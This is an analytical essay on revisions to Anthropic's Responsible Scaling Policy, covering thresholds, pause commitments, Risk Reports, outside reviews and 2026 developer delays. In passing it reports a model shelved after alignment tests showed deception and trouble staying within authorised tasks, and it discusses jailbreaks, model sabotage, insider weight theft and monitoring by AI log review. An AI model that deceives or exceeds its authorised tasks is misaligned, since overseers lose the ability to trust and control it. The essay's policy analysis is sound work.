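Karnofsky gives a more detailed argument, speaking for himself and not for the company. In 2023 he had worked with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, to develop the idea behind such policies. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and began pushing for the rewrite the next month. He is therefore criticising an approach that he helped to create, but also defending a change that he led. His argument runs roughly as follows:

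1. AI changes so fast that a developer cannot reliably predict which commitments will still be good ones in a few years.
2. A rigid commitment that turns out to be wrong stops the company from doing what is safest and directs effort to the wrong work.
3. When crossing a threshold has very costly consequences, people come under pressure to decide that they have not crossed it.
4. When staff find a requirement unreasonable, they are tempted to satisfy its letter instead of its purpose.
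5. Public goals that are ambitious but achievable can drive safety work without most of these costs.

Karnofsky says most about the pressure on risk assessment. Declaring that a model had reached one of the higher thresholds could have obliged Anthropic to stop or slow its work, perhaps for years, with what he saw as little benefit to the public. He felt enormous pressure to find that the models fell short of the threshold, or that the safeguards were on track. He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgements as a result, so his account is evidence only of a temptation. Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, also list this incentive among the main reasons for the rewrite.

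Karnofsky's main example of misdirected effort is security. Anthropic put a lot of work into a few measures against the theft of model weights, especially limits on how fast data can leave its systems. He considers these limits a reasonable bet, but worries that the company neglected many small, dull improvements that would have protected it against a wider range of attacks. Staff also disagreed about what ASL-3 security required. Some thought it had to stop skilled employees with authorised access from stealing the weights, while others had a lower standard in mind. When Anthropic began to prepare for ASL-4, the requirements looked so remote that the choice seemed to be between projects unlikely to succeed and ordinary gradual improvement, and the urgency that had helped with ASL-3 disappeared.

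He offers much less evidence for the claim about the letter of the rules. The claim is plausible, and Leveson also warns about rewarding strict obedience, but he describes no clear example from Anthropic.

Karnofsky also presents good evidence that the old policy worked. He believes that without something very much like the RSP, Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions. Its researchers gave priority to filters called Constitutional Classifiers largely because the policy required strong protection. Using the filters took cooperation from many departments with other priorities. Engineers had to build them into working products and keep them cheap to run, and other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests had been blocked. A publicly declared requirement gave everyone a shared reason to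 do this work. Anthropic also credits the RSP with driving the development of these filters.

Publishing had a similar effect. In May 2025 Anthropic wrote a report explaining why it believed it met the ASL-3 standard. When staff later considered weakening a protection, they often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update. Karnofsky likes this arrangement because it discourages changes that add risk but still allows some of them.

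He concludes that the old policy had force mostly because missing a public goal would be embarrassing, and that the threat of a pause contributed little. The evidence cannot establish this, because Anthropic built its jailbreak defences under a policy that combined a public goal, an achievable standard and a commitment not to proceed without safeguards. As in the Woolworths trial, nobody can tell how much each element contributed. The Roadmap will provide some evidence about how public goals work without a threatened pause, particularly when one of them becomes expensive.

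Karnofsky never intended such policies to make one company pause alone, and he doubts that a voluntary policy would make any leading developer do so for long. Williams and Freund also thought Anthropic was unlikely to keep its commitment to pause. They were unhappy with version 3.0 at first but came to see it more favourably. They think Anthropic could have kept the commitment and paused, kept it but used the exception for careless rivals, or dropped it and explained why. They prefer the last option to a promise the company would not keep, though they also have objections that support fixed limits.

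### Where the argument is Safety-II and where it is competition

Karnofsky's point about risk assessment matches the best-supported part of the New View. Workers who expect punishment hide what they do, and managers who receive bonuses for low injury counts have a reason to underreport injuries. A company that must stop work if it reports a dangerous capability has a similar reason not to find one. Anthropic's Risk Reports are a similar remedy, meant to let the company describe a danger candidly without triggering an automatic penalty.

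The claim that nobody can write good rules for future models resembles Hollnagel's account of intractable systems, which change before anyone can finish describing them. His account probably fits AI development better than it fits most of his own examples. The way surgeons repair broken hips changes little from year to year, but when Anthropic wrote its first RSP, language models mostly answered questions in a chat window, and now they run code and carry out long tasks by themselves. Karnofsky's worry about neglected security work also resembles Dekker's complaint that organisations fuss over a few visible measures and miss others that matter more.

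The resemblance is weaker in who does the adjusting. In Safety-II, the people doing a job adapt to the conditions in front of them, usually in work they repeat often enough to learn from. The evaluation teams in 2024 were in roughly this position. In Version 3.0, however, the company's leaders changed limits that the company had not yet reached. They had implemented ASL-3 and begun planning for ASL-4, but nobody had operated under ASL-4 and found out which parts worked.

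The argument about competitors does not come from safety science at all. A refinery that stops welding until it has a gas detector does not make the refinery next door more likely to explode. Anthropic thinks that AI developers are connected in this way. Let $a$ be the risk that a careful developer adds by continuing, and $c$ the extra risk that would come from everyone else if it paused, for example because it did less safety research and had less influence. Pausing reduces the total risk only if

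$$a > c.$$

Anthropic's case for dropping the unilateral commitment depends on $c$ sometimes being larger than $a$. It may sometimes be, but the company has published no estimate of either quantity, and $a$ presumably grows as models become more dangerous. Karnofsky adds that some rivals would treat a pause as an opportunity, and that a company that stopped alone would look alarmist in the current political climate. These are judgements about markets and politics, so studies of nurses or railway shunters cannot confirm them.

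The two kinds of reason also support different changes. Even without competitors, Anthropic would have trouble predicting which safeguards a future model needed, so it would still have a reason to replace fixed lists of controls with arguments that a model is safe. It would have much less reason to give up the pause. The terms of version 3.0 support this, because Anthropic still promises to delay its models, but only while it believes it has a clear lead. Competition is therefore the main reason it dropped the general commitment to pause.

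Karnofsky's own objection can be made even to the promises that remain. Anthropic has to delay if it finds that it has a clear lead in developing an extremely capable model and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It also has to delay if it finds that all competitors with such models can make that argument and its own protection falls short of theirs. Either finding would be expensive, so its staff would again be under pressure not to make it.

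## The case for fixed limits at AI developers

The critics' argument about drift fits AI developers quite well. Suppose a company has released twenty powerful models without a catastrophe. Even if each release carried a 14% risk, the company would have about a 5% chance of such a record ($0.86^{20} \approx 0.05$). Because each model is more capable than the last, the early releases are also weak evidence about the later ones. Revenue and competition mainly encourage earlier releases, and tests meant to measure the remaining safety margin often give ambiguous results. The critics also think that people judge each departure against the previous one and lose sight of the original standard. Anthropic has revised its RSP eight times since 2023, so those revisions could be used to check whether this has happened there.

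### A promise its author can rewrite

Anthropic's decision to drop its commitment to pause in version 3.0 drew the sharpest criticism from people who had taken the commitment seriously. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* collects many of their objections and adds his own. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, objects that a company cannot find out which firm commitments work best by making some and then replacing them, because a commitment it can replace whenever it likes was never firm.

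A commitment matters only when it makes a company do something it would rather not do, which is also when the company has most reason to rewrite it. This is a good argument for fixing a commitment to a long pause, but it is too strong as a general claim. Anthropic has to publish every change to the RSP, and Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, thinks fear of public embarrassment improved the company's defences against jailbreaks. Mowshowitz agrees that the old commitments did a lot of good while Anthropic treated breaking them as a serious matter. A company will keep a revisable rule as long as following it hurts the company less than the embarrassment of changing it would. That is true of building better filters, but probably not of stopping for a year while rivals take the customers. The embarrassment may also shrink each time a company loosens a rule and suffers little for it.

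Another objection is that people relied on the promise. Habryka says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company as Ulysses was bound to the mast, so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. When someone complained that the policy was unclear about when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a researcher there, replied that the conditions were very clear and that the critic could not have read it. Hubinger also thought there was a substantial chance that the commitments would one day force a pause. Habryka set up a prediction market on whether they would, and after version 3.0 its price was about 0%.

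Anthropic's defenders reply that the company always reserved the right to revise the policy. Hubinger says he claimed only that the lines were clear, not that they would never move. Karnofsky expected fundamental changes from the start, and says he has seen few specific examples of who promised what, or of decisions people based on the promise. His request for specifics is fair, since Habryka's account is mostly about what employees told him. But the right to revise is a weaker defence. Readers of a policy built around "if a model can do this, we will pause until we have these safeguards" would expect the list of safeguards to change, but had much less reason to expect the pause to disappear.

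Hardly any of these critics wanted Anthropic to keep the promise just because it had made it. Habryka calls the old policy unworkable and thinks Anthropic should never have published it. He wants the company to stop building more powerful models, but for other reasons. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic credit for announcing the change in advance instead of quietly changing the rules just before a release. Sam Bowman, another Anthropic researcher, admits that the company misjudged how policy and coordination would develop, but argues that the new commitments still have some force because outsiders can verify more of them. The dispute is mostly about whether Anthropic should have made the promise and how much trust it should lose for breaking it.

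Version 3.0 also changed what Anthropic does when it cannot tell how careful its competitors are. The old policy excused it from holding back only if a rival lacked equivalent protection and Anthropic's own addition to the risk would be small. The new policy promises a delay only if Anthropic has good evidence that it is well ahead or that its rivals are safe. When several companies are close together and know little about each other's safeguards, as will often happen, the old policy required Anthropic to hold back and the new one lets it continue. The burden of proof has moved to whoever wants a delay, but it should rest on whoever wants to continue if the harm would be irreversible and holding back is itself safe.

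Mowshowitz also worries about the effect on other companies. He argues that by accepting the logic of a race, Anthropic leaves its rivals less willing to make sacrifices for safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes a mechanism that supports this worry. He writes that rivals take an interest in a responsible practice once recruits say they chose Anthropic because of it. If recruits stop expecting a promise to pause, that pressure on rivals disappears.

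### Repairs and moved limits

A policy change may fix a rule that works badly, or it may move a limit. One way to tell which is to check whether the company can now do something the old wording forbade.

Hubinger had also pointed to Anthropic's commitment to decide, by the time it reached ASL-3, what would halt scaling after that level. Anthropic withdrew the commitment in version 2.1, on 31 March 2025, and activated ASL-3 less than two months later. It explained that dangerous capabilities do not develop in neat levels, and promised to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. This is a sensible way to organise the work, but the change also moved a limit, because Anthropic could now operate under ASL-3 without having defined the tests for the next level.

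The next amendment came on 14 May 2025, the same month Anthropic activated ASL-3. The security standard already excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning exceptionally skilled employees working for a foreign government. Version 2.2 extended the exclusion to all state-compromised insiders and all sophisticated insiders, which Anthropic called a minor revision to a footnote.

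It reasoned that the main danger ASL-3 addressed was that large numbers of people might use an unguarded model to make weapons, and that they were more likely to get one through a jailbreak than through theft. It also said that few employees could steal the weights. For the risks from automated AI research, its concern was sabotage by the models, which does not usually depend on theft.

These are reasonable arguments about where to spend effort, but the small number of employees is not very reassuring. If 50 people could steal the weights and each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so in a given year, the chance of a theft would be about 5% a year ($1 - 0.999^{50} \approx 0.05$). One theft could give many people an unguarded copy that Anthropic could never recall.

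The May amendment moved a limit so that a company able to stop outside criminals but not a skilled employee would pass, though it would arguably have failed the old standard. Staff had disagreed about whether ASL-3 covered such employees, so Anthropic could fairly say that it was settling an ambiguity, but it chose the reading that was easier to meet, just as the standard was about to apply. Anthropic had reasons for the change, as NASA's managers did each time they accepted more damage to the space shuttle's O-rings, but the reasons it gave do not seem to depend on anything it could have learned only that month.

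Anthropic has made several more changes since version 3.0:

| Version | Change | Repair or moved limit? |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1, April 2026 | Defined the threshold for automated AI research by the pace of AI progress, not by researchers' productivity | Mostly a repair |
| 3.2, April 2026 | Let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | Tightened a check |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern" | Anthropic's explanation fits either |
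| 3.4, July 2026 | Ruled that steady or slowing AI progress cannot meet the AI research threshold | Moved a limit, with a reason |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Guaranteed the unredacted Risk Report to at least 200 employees, where previously all staff with regular clearance received it | Loosened a check |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Required Anthropic to disclose when it redacts a public Risk Report | Tightened a check, though it already did this |

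The changes to the AI research threshold matter most. The threshold is a warning that AI systems are speeding up the development of better AI systems, which could then speed up development further. In version 3.0, Anthropic wrote of compressing two years of progress into one. Some readers took this to mean doubling the pace of progress, and others doubling each researcher's output.

The two readings are far apart. In Anthropic's own example, computing power and better algorithms each multiply a model's capability by 3 in a normal year, for a total of 9. Doubling the pace means fitting two such years into one, for a total of 81. If computing power still grows only threefold, algorithms have to supply the other factor of 27, which is $3^3$, so they must improve three times as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, makes a similar estimate and adds that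 researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, progress in algorithms grows with the square root of labour, and researchers must work

$$3^2 = 9 \text{ times as fast.}$$

Merely doubling their productivity would speed up algorithmic progress by a factor of about 1.4 and overall progress by about 21%. Anyone who had understood the threshold as doubled productivity would see version 3.1 as a large concession. But "two years of progress in one" more naturally describes the pace of progress than productivity, so Anthropic's claim that it was clarifying the text is believable.

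Version 3.4 added that the threshold is not met if AI tools are only keeping progress steady while other sources of progress decline. Anthropic excluded this case because the threshold is meant to capture the start of runaway acceleration. The amendment took effect a week before the cut-off date for the August Risk Report, in which Anthropic estimated the acceleration at less than a factor of two. The timing looks bad, but the exclusion probably did not decide the result, because progress was speeding up, not holding steady.

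Anthropic then told investors that it had met the threshold, a conclusion it had an incentive to avoid. Zinner (2026) quotes the stock market filing, dated 10 November, in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. Anthropic based its conclusion on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. This counts against the suspicion that Anthropic keeps redefining the threshold to avoid ever reaching it.

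Version 2.1 also had a threshold for dramatic acceleration, worded differently, but it required safeguards once the threshold was met. Without them, Anthropic would have had to hold back or use its exception for careless rivals. Under version 3.4, Anthropic instead plans to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for signs of trouble, pursue ambitious security research, assess its models' behaviour systematically, and submit its reports on all this to outside review. Anthropic removed the stopping rule less than nine months before it reached the threshold, which is the critics' best evidence that its limits drift.

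The New View's defence of workers who adapt does not extend to the executives who approved these changes. A nurse who works around a rule is responding to the patient in front of her. Someone else wrote the rule, and it stays in place, so a colleague or an inspector can later compare it with what she did. Executives who rewrite a rule change it for everyone and remove the standard others could judge them by. They are also responsible for the company's revenue. They may still be right, but they lack the closeness to the work that is the usual reason for trusting an adaptation.

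### Three limits put to the test

The test for a hard limit has five criteria: the harm is irreversible, feedback comes late, the person deciding gains from crossing the limit, people can check whether it has been crossed, and obeying it is safe. The results are quite different for an evaluation deadline, a capability threshold and a pause condition.

A deadline for testing models every few months is easy to check, and a busy company gains by missing it. But a test that finishes three days late seldom does irreversible harm, and the delay is obvious at once. The company can move the date by a week or so if it records the delay, but it should not release a model before the tests are finished, because it cannot undo the harm once people have used the model to do damage. That rule meets all the conditions for a fixed limit, and waiting for a test result is about as safe as waiting for a gas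 reading.

The AI research threshold has the opposite problem. The harm could be irreversible, and Anthropic says that much of its evidence comes from lagging indicators, which show faster progress only after the research behind it has happened. The company also benefits if it finds that it has not crossed the threshold. But nobody can measure directly whether it has. METR had access to Anthropic's private figures and, according to Zinner, calculated that they implied an acceleration of 1.97 by mid-July, against a threshold of 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold, although most of the researchers involved leaned towards thinking they had not.

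A limit this hard to measure needs a margin. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3. If that is a 95% range and future estimates are equally uncertain, anyone wanting 95% confidence that the true figure is under 2 would need an estimate below about 1.4. A company that wants to act before the true figure passes 2 should therefore start when the estimate reaches about 1.4. It could also let an outside evaluator decide whether the evidence has reached that point, which would remove the temptation that Karnofsky described.

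A **pause condition** looks like the best candidate for a fixed limit, except that obeying it may not be safe. The harm could be catastrophic, a company may get no warning, its executives gain enormously by continuing, and an inspector with access can check whether a large training run has started. But if Anthropic is right that one company stopping alone could raise the total risk, a hard rule to stop could trap that company much as the locked doors trapped the passengers at Meudon.

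Anthropic's argument has little force against a pause condition that binds every leading developer. If all of them must stop at the same point, pausing does not hand the lead to a careless rival. Anthropic accepts much of this, since it writes in the RSP that outside bodies with authority over all the relevant developers would probably be the best way to implement its recommendations. The test therefore supports a fixed pause condition more strongly in law than in one company's policy. In the meantime, a company could still bind itself to a shorter pause, such as a fixed delay of a month after crossing a threshold, while outsiders examine the evidence. It would lose little of its lead by doing so.

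### What would make drift visible

Drift is hardest to notice when each step is small and official. Anthropic publishes redlines, copies of the RSP that mark what has changed, for most minor amendments, but its log has none for version 3.0, the rewrite that changed the most. A redline also shows only the latest changes, not how far a limit has moved over several versions. Anthropic handles its safety goals better, keeping the original wording and target date in a public archive when it completes or substantially changes a goal. Someone outside the company could keep a similar record for the RSP by comparing every new version with the first.

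Reports of noncompliance reveal a different kind of drift, in which practice departs from the written policy. Under version 3.4, staff can report a suspected breach to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to others, including an executive who does not answer to that officer. The board gets an update every quarter, and a third party checks about once a year whether Anthropic followed its main procedures. If a report proves correct and involves a serious risk, Anthropic must tell the board and "may" tell the public. None of these checks would detect a breach if the company had officially changed the limit, because nobody would be in breach.

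The Risk Reports have already revealed one large gap. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, which draws on the August report, describes eleven months in which contractors' conversations with the models ran without the filters against chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models, those that pursue goals their developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low". Both disclosures support Karnofsky's view that a company will report bad news more candidly if no automatic penalty follows. The gap also shows the limits of a fixed commitment, since it occurred even though Anthropic had promised to maintain the filters whatever its competitors did.

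Outside reviewers can find mistakes that a company misses or would prefer to ignore. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February report where the company argued that its models posed very little risk of automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion, partly because of later evidence, but found the report's own evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no".

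The terms of these reviews leave Anthropic with a lot of control. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined another part of the August report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review's publication or redact any of it, but did neither. It gave the evaluators far more data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

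That kind of secrecy is hard to avoid, since the details might speed up a rival. But publishing a verdict reveals much less than publishing the evidence behind it. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, and could disclose that redactions had affected its report. Anthropic could go further and agree in advance to treat the evaluator's judgement on a threshold as final. It has begun to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's, who would be well placed to make that judgement.

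The Trust is a weaker check than its powers suggest. By August it could request an outside review of any Risk Report, but it had not requested one for the August report, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*. The founders and employees together can also overrule the Trust, as Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) notes, citing Anthropic's prospectus.

Laws can make it an offence to break a published framework. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework, follow it, and explain any material change within 30 days. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, is similar. In the European Union, developers can sign a code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code requires them to write a safety framework and give it to the European Commission's AI Office.

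These laws discourage a company from quietly ignoring its own rules, but SB 53 leaves the company free to write weaker ones if it explains them. Anthropic also covers some of its legal duties in documents separate from the RSP, so breaking an RSP commitment does not necessarily break the law. Amodei now wants legislation to go further and require testing. He also wants it to set "speed limits" that would prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and these would be the first limits that a developer could not edit.

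### The decisions of autumn 2026

Two leading developers held back in autumn 2026, which gives some evidence about whether written rules or discretion decide such cases. Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of its standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The reported problems included deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

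Jain's explanation suggests that some kind of rule decided the matter and held despite a planned product launch. But a "standard" can be a pass mark the company fixed before the tests or a judgement its managers made after seeing the results. OpenAI was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework around that time, which makes it harder to trace the decision to a published rule. If the company had announced a pass mark beforehand, outsiders could tell whether the next model had improved or the company had changed the mark.

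Anthropic's decision is easier to classify as discretionary. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safeguards could keep up. Amodei calls the company's steps voluntary and unilateral, whereas the delay would have been compulsory if the RSP's commitment to delay when clearly in the lead had applied.

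The written policy may still have contributed. Twenty days earlier Anthropic had told investors that it had met its AI research threshold, and carrying on as before would have been awkward. Its October roadmap also included a plan to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027*, 2026), but neither document required the company to stop anything.

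Supporters of version 3.0 can fairly point out that Anthropic delayed a model though no rule required it to. In October Mowshowitz had concluded from the prospectus that the company would not slow down on its own, and about a month later it did. But Anthropic gave up little by delaying. Smaller research projects continued, and forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Mowshowitz has promised to admit he was wrong about Anthropic if it ever pauses for an extended period at a significant sacrifice, but a six-week delay before one training run probably does not qualify.

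As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, the work of making models more powerful. This wait would make a good hard limit because an evaluator inside the company could easily check it and Anthropic would give up little by obeying it. Amodei hopes to formalise the company's steps over time. Until he does, Anthropic can end the experiment whenever it likes, and in January the people who have been waiting to start training will also decide whether security is good enough to start.
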